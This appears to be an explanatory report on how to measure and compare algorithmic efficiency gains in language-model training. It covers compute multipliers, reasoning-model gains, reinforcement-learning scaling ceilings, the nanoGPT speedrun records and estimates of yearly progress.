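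Both rates are correct. The design's advantage over the LSTM grows because compute budgets are growing, while its advantage over the dense transformer is fixed because Gundlach and colleagues assume that this gain is constant. Someone who saw only the comparison with the LSTM could easily conclude that researchers were producing a steady stream of new ideas, even though nobody in the example discovers anything after the first year.

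The exact rate of 63% is sensitive to how it is calculated. At the 4.2x yearly growth in training budgets that the paper cites, the fitted curves shown earlier give about 49% a year counting the LSTM's compute and about 75% counting the transformer's. The 0% rate assumes that a mixture of experts gives a constant 2x gain. If that gain instead grows with compute, as the Ling team's formula predicts, the same series would improve by about 15% a year against a dense transformer, again without any new discovery.

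If compute budgets grow 4.2x a year and the baseline follows Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, the advantage of the best division over that rule would shrink slightly between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. It would grow by about 38% a year from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, and by about 67% a year from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP.

A company deciding whether to adopt a method cares about the multiplier over its current method at the budget it plans to spend. Amodei's three sizes presumably describe gains of that kind, since no frontier company still compares its models with LSTMs. The 340x figure is historical and measures how much more compute the old design would have needed. It shouldn't be compared with a company's 1.2x as if a single team had found a 340x improvement, because when researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, training budgets were far smaller and so was its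 advantage.

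## Gains from post-training and reasoning

The multipliers discussed so far come from pretraining, where researchers can compare losses. Post-training often doesn't lower that loss. A model that learns to use a calculator predicts ordinary web text no better than before, but it gets more arithmetic right. To express such a gain as a compute multiplier, researchers estimate how much more pretraining compute would have raised the benchmark score by the same amount.

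### Turning a benchmark score into compute

One example in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* concerns a verifier, a model that rates many candidate solutions to a math problem so that the system can submit the best one. Lightman and colleagues had trained some verifiers on whether the final answer was right and others on human judgments of every step. Judging every step raised the score by about 8 percentage points. With final-answer verifiers, a model with about 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 72% instead of 52%, a gain of 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, then

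compute multiplier = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

This estimate uses only two model sizes, and small errors in the scores change it a lot. A gain of 6 points would have given a multiplier of about 5, and a gain of 10 points a multiplier of about 14.

Often there are too few models to fit a line. One can still set a lower bound on the multiplier if a small model with the enhancement beats a larger one without it. Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters that can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on questions about facts, math and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the multiplier on those questions is more than about 20.

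### The 2023 survey of enhancements

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to compare post-training techniques in this way. They took their data from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments of their own. The survey covered tools, prompting, choosing among candidate solutions, fine-tuning on better data, and scaffolding, meaning programs that structure a model's work and pass information between copies of it. Most of the multipliers were above 5x, and some were above 20x.

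| Technique | Multiplier | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of running the model, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | over 20x on facts, math and dates; over 7x on question answering; none on translation | 0.1% | 1x |
| Chain of thought: prompting a model to reason step by step | about 9x or more on several benchmarks | none | up to 10x |
| LATS: scaffolding that explores and revises many solutions | over 10x on a coding benchmark | none | 80x |
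| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26x on a math benchmark | 0.05% | 200x |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5x on science and technology; over 67x on harder math | 10% | 1x |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences | over 3,900x at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | 1x |

Most of these gains are limited to certain tasks. Training a model with 20 times the compute would make it better at almost everything, but Toolformer does not translate significantly better even though one of its tools is a translator. InstructGPT's 3,900x gain is measured by human raters' preferences, which are what its training optimized, and Davidson and colleagues consider the figure too optimistic.

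The survey probably overstates typical gains. For each benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest multiplier that a valid comparison gave, and inventors tend to publish results on benchmarks that suit their technique. Multipliers are also inflated on benchmarks where more pretraining hardly helps, because matching even a modest improvement would take an enormous amount of compute. When Minerva also took a majority vote among many answers, a straight-line fit gave it a multiplier of 1.2 million on one math benchmark and 6 on another. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.

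The estimated compute multiplier for chain-of-thought prompting depended heavily on which models were compared. On two math benchmarks, prompting Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model to reason step by step helped more than switching to the 540-billion version, which had taken about 9 times as much compute to train. But Google had trained both on the same 780 billion tokens, far too few for the larger model. By the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the larger model's extra compute lowered the loss only about as much as a 3x increase split well between model size and training data would have. With newer models of 52 and 175 billion parameters, Davidson and colleagues found multipliers of just 1.2x to 2x on seven benchmarks. Most of these tasks were also less mathematical, which would reduce the gain. On an eighth benchmark, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so they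 could not calculate a meaningful multiplier.

Developers have since moved from prompting models to reason step by step to training them to do so, which makes the survey's figure for chain of thought largely out of date. Researchers also have a better way to convert scores into compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a model's pretraining compute and an S-shaped curve to predict the score the model can attain after post-training. The curve's calibration error was 2.2% on data unlike the data used to fit it. A multiplier calculated from such a curve would compare a new technique with good existing post-training rather than with a model that has only been pretrained.

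### The 10x estimate for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

One analysis fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. It used the curve to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the multiplier was about 9x for o1 at its high reasoning setting. The analysis also covered high-school competition problems (MATH level 5) and a mock version of the AIME, another math competition. The results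 ranged from about 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x.

The range was similar for Anthropic's models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. With the largest thinking budget Ho and Berg tested, the multiplier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 4 times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA diamond. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection and gained more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. They gained little in creative writing or in guessing where someone took a photograph. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so the share of real work that benefits little is probably higher than 10%.

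The method could also underestimate the gain. OpenAI improved its pretraining methods from one GPT model to the next, so part of the rise in scores that the curve attributes to compute came from better methods. Compute alone would have raised scores more slowly, so GPT-4o would have needed more of it to catch up.

Ho and Berg thought the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. This is doubtful at frontier budgets, because Gundlach and colleagues' curves show the transformer's advantage over the LSTM already exceeding 10x at 10¹⁷ FLOP and growing with more compute. However, those curves measure loss, not success on hard problems.

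The 10x figure excludes the compute used to run the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. Since gains multiply, an even split of 10x means about 3.2x from each.

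By a rough calculation, the extra compute needed to run a reasoning model cancels the saving in training once the model has written about 30 times as many tokens as it read in pretraining. The comparison is with a conventional model given 10 times the training compute, divided evenly between size and text. That model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and use about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The reasoning model writes 20 to 60 times as many tokens, so each answer takes 6 to 19 times as much compute as the larger model's would. The calculation assumes six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token written. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the saving would be gone after about 450 trillion written tokens, which a very popular model might reach but a research model never will.

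Because of this trade-off, people disagree about whether estimates of algorithmic progress should include reasoning. In an exchange about *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant listed reasoning training among the reasons an estimate was too high. Another replied that the same objection could apply to the transformer, which is plainly algorithmic progress, but conceded that comparing models with very different running costs might be improper.

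### A multiplier or a new thing to scale

Amodei treats reinforcement learning separately from his compute multipliers. Under the heading "shifting the paradigm", he describes it as a second stage of training with its own scaling curve. In January 2025, companies were still near the start of that curve, and he wrote that raising spending on this stage from $0.1 million to $1 million was "enough to get huge gains".

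If reasoning counts as a multiplier, it is a good recent example of the 10x gains, the largest he describes. If it doesn't, he meant other discoveries, and the gains from reasoning are additional.

The choice also affects forecasts of future progress. A company gets the benefit of an ordinary multiplier when it adopts the method, but the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on how much compute the company uses for it. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek used 100,000 chip hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. That was 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have increased total training compute by only about a third, but a further tenfold increase would have made the total about 3.5 times as large again. OpenAI quickly made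 an increase like the first one, using more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. The early gains required little additional compute because reinforcement learning was such a small part of training, so a forecaster who treated them as a normal year's progress would expect too much.

The multiplier must also account for post-training compute when it is large. Ho and Berg could almost ignore it because they thought the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on. If a company used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and the result would otherwise have needed 10 times the pretraining compute, the multiplier on total training compute would be 5x.

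### Speed and ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also has methods that developers can improve, and some of these improvements have multipliers of their own, measured in reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip hours comparing such changes, mostly on a model of 8 billion parameters that practised math problems. They tracked its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems held out from training, and described each run with the curve

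R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Solving for C gives the compute needed to reach a target R:

C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

When two methods have the same ceiling, the multiplier is the ratio of the compute they need to reach any given pass rate below it. For example, Khatri and colleagues compared two loss functions, which determine how rewards change the parameters, in an otherwise identical recipe. The ceilings were similar, but B was 2.01 for the better function, CISPO, and 1.77 for the other. If both had the same midpoint, CISPO's multiplier would be about 1.16x for reaching 90% of the total gain and 1.36x for reaching 99%.

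Another change, PipelineRL, lets the chips that generate answers keep running while other chips update the model. It reached nearly the same ceiling much sooner, mainly because chips spent less time idle. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in chip hours, so much of this gain would disappear if compute were measured in FLOP instead.

Other changes raise the ceiling. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them round numbers slightly differently, which disturbs training. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer reduced the problem and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three runs of the researchers' final recipe suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 for a ceiling, so this difference is unlikely to be noise.

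The change has no single multiplier. Suppose that both versions had the same midpoint and a B of 2, values chosen only for illustration. The starting pass rate then cancels out, and the multiplier depends on the target:

| Target pass rate | Multiplier from raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3x |
| 50% | 2.3x |
| 51% | 3.2x |
| 51.9% | 9.5x |
| 52% or more | none, because the old method never gets there |

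A developer could report a gain near any of Amodei's three sizes from the same pair of curves, depending on the performance level chosen for the comparison. As with the loss floor in pretraining, the multiplier grows without limit as that level approaches the old method's ceiling and is undefined beyond it.

A short test can even favour the wrong method. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but reached higher performance in the end. Larger batches had the same effect. Measured early in training, both changes would have had a compute multiplier below 1.

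Whether a change raises the ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 chip hours each. Most reversions barely changed the ceiling and mainly reduced speed. Even the 32-bit fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) says that the design of the loss and numerical precision mainly affect efficiency, while data, the quality of answer-checking and the model's architecture can move the ceiling. This classification fits the tests on the finished recipe better than the tests on the original baseline, where changes to the loss and precision both raised the ceiling.

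### How certain the ceilings are

Khatri and colleagues estimate ceilings by extrapolating a fitted curve. Their predictions matched the later parts of the runs well, but they usually extrapolated to only twice the compute used for the fit, and at most to about three times.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can reliably identify a ceiling only from runs long enough to flatten out. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve, so they fitted a straight line instead, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. On such a line, a change that adds d points at equal compute has a multiplier of 10^(d/b), which is finite for any d. The same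 early results can therefore give a finite multiplier under a straight line and none under a curve with a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived both shapes as approximations from a single theoretical model. In their experiments, the fitted curves predicted later training better for some training problems and test topics than for others.

Shen and colleagues found that models with longer pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and gained more from each further tenfold increase in that amount. The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also changed as budgets grew. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. A multiplier for a reinforcement learning method therefore depends on the starting model as well as the compute budget.

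The result can reverse when models get more attempts per problem. In the larger chess models, reinforcement learning hardly changed the chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts, and extra pretraining often helped more. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, and especially in math, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but worse with 1,024. Measured at 1,024 attempts, the multiplier in those cases would be below 1. On BoxNet, however, a task the original model rarely solved, one model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

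## How gains combine, and how many there are of each size

People usually assume that efficiency gains multiply, so a 2x change and a 3x change together give 6x. This is correct if each change saves the same fraction of compute whatever else is in the training recipe. Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption and found that some changes saved much less compute together than their separate multipliers implied. If gains overlap like this, a company has to find more of them to keep the same pace of progress.

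### One shortfall, measured twice

Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer by replacing four parts of their modern design with older versions: the activation function, the normalization, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying their separate estimates for these parts gives a predicted efficiency gain of 3.55x for the modern design over the Retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33x.

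They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the component gains by the gain from switching from the LSTM to the Retro transformer gave a predicted gain of 21.7x, but they measured 7.9x.

The LSTM comparison adds almost no new evidence. The predicted 21.7x includes the 3.55x, so the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer must have been about 6.1x. Multiplying 6.1 by the measured 1.33 gives 8.1, very close to the measured 7.9x, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four parts.

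The size of the overlap is also uncertain. The 1.33x comes from fitted scaling curves, which Gundlach and colleagues did not make for each component. The alternative figure of 2.7x comes from individual training curves, which is probably closer to how they measured the components. On a logarithmic scale, 2.7x is 78% of the predicted gain and 1.33x is only 23%, so the overlap could be mild or severe. Gundlach and colleagues also fitted the scaling curves to runs of at least 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the modern transformer reaches the loss of 5.3 used for the component tests with about 10¹⁵. If they took the 1.33x at that loss, they were extrapolating.

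This was also only one combination of four parts, tested in very small models, so it doesn't show whether the parts would overlap as much in a model a thousand times larger.

### Adding a part or taking one away

Gundlach and colleagues compare the shortfall to fitting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine could run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much modern engines had contributed. Optimizers and networks can be similarly mismatched. Adam helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

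A made-up example shows how much the direction of the test matters. Suppose that parts A and B work well only together, and that reaching a certain loss takes these amounts of compute:

| Design | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| Old design | 200 |
| Old design with A | 180 |
| Old design with B | 180 |
| New design with both | 100 |

Together, the two parts give a 2x gain. Adding each part separately to the old design gives two gains of 1.11x, which multiply to 1.23x. Removing each part separately from the new design gives two gains of 1.8x, which multiply to 3.24x. If the two parts solved the same problem instead, adding them separately would overstate the total and removing them separately would understate it.

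Adding A and then B gives gains of 1.11x and 1.8x, which multiply to 2x. Gains measured one after another at the same target always multiply to the correct total, although the order affects how much of the gain is attributed to each change. A company whose teams all test their ideas against the same old baseline can't simply multiply the results. Reflection AI largely avoids this problem by replacing its baseline as it accepts changes.

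Gundlach and colleagues discount for overlap in their historical total of 3,360x, where the small component gains and mixture of experts together contribute only 2.6x. Without the discount, the total would be about 9,000x, roughly halfway to Ho and colleagues' 22,000x on a logarithmic scale. For small models, however, Gundlach and colleagues multiply the measured 7.9x by published figures for mixture of experts, data and tokenizers to get about 76x, without discounting for overlap among these.

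### The nanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of successive gains comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target matches the loss of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's replication of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. His code took 45 minutes to reach it. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the contest's code repository, lists 41 records up to October 2025, when the time had fallen to 2.345 minutes.

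Each record builds on earlier ones, so the ratios between successive times multiply to the total speed-up. That total is 19.7x after allowing for a change in the timing rules and newer software. The 40 steps break down as follows:

| Speed-up over the previous record | Number of steps | Combined speed-up | Share of total progress, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x or more | 5 | 5.0x | 54% |
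| 1.1x to 1.2x | 4 | 1.6x | 16% |
| 1.05x to 1.1x | 9 | 1.8x | 20% |
| under 1.05x | 22 | 1.4x | 10% |

The median step was about 1.03x and the largest was 1.47x. The five largest steps all occurred by November 2024, when the recipe was still fairly weak. According to a comment preserved in Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of an older version of the contest's page, the starting code was closer to a replication of GPT-2 than to optimized training, and many of the winning techniques were completely standard. None of the last 20 steps reached 1.04x.

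Some records combine several ideas. The 1.47x record combined four changes, which would be worth about 1.10x each if they contributed equally. Other ideas are spread over several records. The Muon optimizer accounts for three: its introduction, a set of improvements, and a version that spread its extra work across the chips. Together these multiply to 1.6x, more than any single step. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for 16 individual changes from the summer and autumn of 2025. The two largest each saved about 4 seconds from a run of well over two minutes, a speed-up of less than 1.03x.

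A run of tiny gains is weak evidence that a field has run out of ideas, because somewhat larger gains can follow. In January 2026, ClassicLarry (*New Record*, 2026) reduced the number of training steps from 1,765 to 1,600, a 1.10x gain, mainly by giving the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens. This saved 5.6 seconds, a gain of between 1.04x and 1.07x in time, based on the records before and after. Wang (2026) reported that the record had fallen to 77.34 seconds by June 2026. The record training time improved by only about 1.3x between January and October 2025, but by another 1.8x in the following eight months.

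### Engineering and algorithms

Judging by their descriptions, about nine of the 40 steps changed only the software or the number format, and together they gave about 1.4x. One of these, an upgrade to a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, gave 1.09x. Several other steps mixed engineering with changes to the model. Engineering accounts for about 9 of the 28 seconds saved by the 16 changes from 2025.

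Hans Gundlach's 2026 analysis of the contest, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, attributes only about 1.1x to anything other than a reduction in FLOP. The figure is rough because he had two AI systems estimate the FLOP of each record. The 1.1x can still be consistent with the 1.4x, because engineers spend part of their effort recovering speed lost to other changes. Muon reduced the number of training steps but added work to each one, and a later record recovered some of that time. The recovery appears as a gain in the record list, but comparing total time with total FLOP shows only the net effect.

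The same problem could inflate the gains that companies report. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines that Anthropic buys more chips, and that the extra traffic between them cuts the share of their top speed it can use from 60% to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. They might reasonably call this a 1.5x gain, but each chip does no more than it did before the expansion. Multiplying the larger number of chips by 1.5 would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects, without inside evidence, that some of Amodei's multipliers are of this kind. He says he is not an expert and has no experience training language models.

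### How far the contest's results carry over

Most of the speed-up carried over to a somewhat larger model. In January 2025 the contest opened a second track for models of about 350 million parameters. Jordan scaled up the small model's recipe and cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a speed-up of 11.9x, compared with 15.0x from the same techniques on the small model. Later records on the larger track each improved the time by less than 1.05x.

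An older version of the recipe, from October 2024, was 2.5x cheaper than Karpathy's for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.4x to 3.8x faster on the small model. These figures are harder to compare because the larger models had to match on a benchmark rather than on loss.

Jordan agrees that several techniques are unlikely to work in larger models, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on its output scores. A record on the larger track also removed the 8-bit arithmetic that an earlier record had added to the small model's output layer. Small fixed delays also matter in a run of about two minutes. Fetching data in the background saved about 1.5 seconds, or 1% of the time, but saving 1.5 seconds would make no measurable difference to a run lasting months.

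The contest also excludes several sources of large gains. Entrants can't choose better training text, and the loss target and small model leave little room to find gains that appear only with more compute. A better tokenizer, which the rules forbid, let one entrant beat the record at the time by 1.08x. The contest shows how many small improvements people can find in one design at one scale, but the absence of 10x gains there is weak evidence about whether they exist elsewhere.

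### Amodei's three sizes against the published gains

Published gains do cover all of Amodei's three sizes, but not equally well:

| Size | Published examples | What the comparison was against |
|---|---|---|
| about 1.2x | SwiGLU, 1.17x; Muon on retest, 1.1x to 1.4x; Reflection AI's web-text classifier, 1.35x | mostly current methods |
| about 2x | normalizing before each block, 1.87x; AdamW over SGD, 1.67x | methods that frontier companies had long abandoned |
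| about 10x | transformer over LSTM, 7x to 26x between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP; very sparse mixture of experts, 7x at 10²² FLOP; reasoning training, about 10x on some benchmarks | older designs, or the same model without reasoning |

The smallest size of gain that Amodei describes has the best support, but single ideas that give less than 1.2x are much more common, both in the speedrun and among published changes to the transformer. He leaves these out, perhaps because employees of large companies don't report gains as small as 1.03x to the chief executive.

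The 2x gains have the weakest support, because hardly any published test shows a single change saving half the compute against a good current recipe. But a company could easily record a 2x gain by adopting several changes at once. Two bundles as large as the biggest speedrun record, or two of the steps towards a sparser mixture of experts, would be enough.

The 10x gains are real but hard to count. There are four candidates from about seven years: the transformer, the better split between model size and data, sparse mixtures of experts, and reasoning training. If each had been worth 10x when developers adopted it, these four alone would have raised efficiency by almost 4x a year. But several of them gave much smaller gains at the compute budgets of the time, and real models gained only about 3x to 6x from the better split. A company adopting one of these methods early would probably have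 recorded a medium-sized gain.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, on a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of total progress up to 2023, the better split between model size and data for 16%, and everything else they include for 12%. In the speedrun, the largest single step accounts for only 13%. The results differ mostly because the historical estimate compares designs while budgets grow enormously, whereas the speedrun keeps improving one small transformer.

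Gundlach thinks the modest size of most speedrun records supports the view that a few great algorithms drive progress, but the contest is weak evidence for this. Although the five largest steps account for just over half of the progress, three of them combined several changes, and the other 35 steps still multiply to a 3.9x gain.

### Failed ideas, inflated claims and secret methods

Published multipliers are a biased sample, because researchers have more reason to publish a 2x gain than a failure, and many claimed gains shrink when others retest them. Muon's gain fell from 2x to between 1.1x and 1.4x, which on a logarithmic scale is only one seventh to one half of the original claim. A count based on the original papers would therefore include too many medium-sized gains and too few small ones.

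People who find that a gain is smaller than claimed may also have nowhere to publish. A hidden comment in the older speedrun page that Trendshift preserves describes someone who finds better settings for AdamW and closes most of the gap between it and a new optimizer. The writer expects that result to be lost unless the person works at a frontier company and can write it up internally. If so, these companies know more than outsiders about which published gains are real.

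Failures are also missing from lists of records. The AI company Prime Intellect had AI agents search for improvements on the contest's optimizer track, and released the logs of about 10,000 runs. The search reduced the steps needed from 2,990 to 2,930, a gain of 1.02x. Many of the runs were probably variations on the same settings, so there were probably fewer failed ideas than failed runs. The agents were good at tuning and at combining known methods, but they had trouble inventing new ones and relied on human records to keep improving.

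Even the speedrun's rules allow some doubtful gains. Entrants normally have to show statistically that their average loss reaches 3.28, but the organizers waive this for changes that affect only the software. Records 22 to 25 used the exemption, and later tests suggested that all four had an average loss of about 3.281. Jordan thinks he caused the error when he retimed an earlier record. On Gundlach and colleagues' scaling curve, a difference of 0.001 at this loss equals roughly 1% of compute. That is small compared with the four records' combined gain of 1.04x, but about as large as three of the individual gains.

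Company secrecy biases the sample in the other direction, because outsiders could be missing the large gains that Amodei describes. Correcting the published claims downwards or counting the speedrun's records doesn't solve this, so public evidence can't establish the ratio of small to large gains inside these companies.

### How many gains make 4x a year

We can still check whether Amodei's sizes fit his guess of 4x a year by counting how many gains of each size that pace would require, as shown in the table below. The last two columns allow for overlap between gains. They use the two estimates from the Retro transformer, where the combined gain was 78% or 23% of its predicted size on a logarithmic scale.

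| Size of each gain | Needed for 4x a year without overlap | If 78% remains | If 23% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.034x (the median speedrun step) | 41 a year | 53 a year | 184 a year |
| 1.2x | 7.6 a year | 9.7 a year | 34 a year |
| 2x | 2 a year | 2.6 a year | 8.9 a year |
| 10x | one every 20 months | one every 16 months | one every 4.5 months |

The last column is a pessimistic case that applies only if a company measures its gains separately and they overlap as much as the four old parts did under the lower estimate. The column without overlap applies to a company that tests each change on top of the previous ones.

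The sizes of the gains also limit how often they can occur. A company that found one 1.2x gain a month, each on top of the last, would improve by 8.9x a year from those gains alone. If 4x a year is right, either "frequently" means less than once a month, or many of the gains overlap or never make it into the final recipe. A company that found one 2x gain a year and one 10x gain every five years would need only one or two 1.2x gains a year to reach 4x.

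Byrnes's own estimate implies a much slower pace. He thinks improvements to the core learning method, other than the transformer and the better split between model size and data, have probably cut the compute needed by less than 10x since 2018. That equals fewer than 13 gains of 1.2x, or fewer than two a year. His estimate leaves out better data, longer texts and hardware-specific engineering, and he bases much of it on the work of Gundlach and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence. To reach Amodei's 4x a year, the gains Byrnes leaves out and the companies' unpublished methods would have to contribute about 3x a year.

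## How fast efficiency improves each year

Outsiders can't add up the gains that companies keep secret, so researchers estimate the yearly rate from finished models. They collect the training compute, release date and performance of many published models, and work out how much of the improvement in performance can't be explained by growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure technical progress, which is to attribute to better technology any growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain.

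This method doesn't require knowing how much each change contributed. But the remainder also includes the effects of anything the researcher left out or measured badly. If the calculation underestimates how much of the improvement came from compute, it overestimates how much came from efficiency.

### Image recognition

The simplest way to measure efficiency gains is to fix a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. Gundlach and colleagues report that by 2019 a network could match it with 44 times less training compute. Amodei's figure of about 1.7x a year comes from this result.

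*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, shows that Hernandez and Brown's pace might vary by around a factor of ten depending on whether the target accuracy is easy or hard to reach. Older networks can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra compute, so newer methods don't seem to save much, but older networks might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, so Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.7x a year may be too low.

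*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate was faster. They found that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 9 months, a 2.5x efficiency gain per year. Their 95% confidence interval was 4 to 25 months, or 8x to 1.4x per year.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

For language models, the best-known estimate is the 2024 one by Ho and colleagues, who used data on 231 models. They started from the kind of loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used and added two factors for efficiency:

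L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. The factor q_N measures how efficiently a model uses its parameters, and q_D how efficiently it uses its training tokens. If q_D doubles, half as many tokens have the same effect. Ho and colleagues assumed that each factor grows at a constant rate and estimated the rates that best fit the published losses.

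One study found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. The 95% interval that Tadepalli quotes, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to gains of 1.8x to 6.3x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study. Epoch AI reports that with updated data the interval widened to 1.5x to 64x, though the central estimate stayed at about 3x.

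The yearly rate of 2.8x doesn't quite match the 22,000x total that people usually quote with it. Over eleven years, 2.8x a year compounds to more than 80,000x, while a total of 22,000x works out to about 2.5x a year.

### Companies choose their compute

The formula treats all models from the same year as equally well designed. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some companies have better methods than others, and that companies choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, for instance in smaller experiments. This can bias the estimate in either direction.

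If the companies with the best methods also use the most training data, their losses are low partly because of their methods, but the formula attributes this to the data. Data then looks more useful than it is, and the estimate of yearly progress comes out too low. The estimate comes out too high if companies with better methods use less data, because data then looks less useful than it is. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic's methods are so good that it can beat xAI, a rival developer, with a modest amount of data, and it sees no reason to use more.

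Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a company's methods and its amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much he let quality vary between companies.

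Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate may be too high. Their fit put β, which measures how quickly loss falls as data grows, at about 0.04, but experiments that keep the training method fixed put it at about 0.37. Calculating the yearly rate involves dividing by β, so a β nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of their models.

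Gundlach and colleagues write that Whitfill's correction may reduce estimated progress by about an order of magnitude. The correction divides a logarithmic rate by nine, which is equivalent to taking the ninth root of the total, so 22,000x would become about 3x rather than roughly 2,000x. That can't be right, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already about 14x in small experiments. Selection bias therefore can't explain the whole difference in β, but even a much weaker bias would matter. If the estimated logarithmic rate were double the true rate, progress would be 1.7x a year and the total about 150x.

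### Estimates from prices and benchmarks

Amodei's guess of 4x a year is well within the 2024 study's uncertainty range, but he gave no data to show which part of that range is right.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), which Gundlach also worked on, estimated efficiency gains in running models rather than training them. According to Tadepalli, it tracked the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond with open-weight models. Any company can offer these models, so competition should keep their prices close to what they cost to run. After allowing for hardware that became about 1.3x more cost-effective each year, the gain was 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. The data covered few models and a short period.

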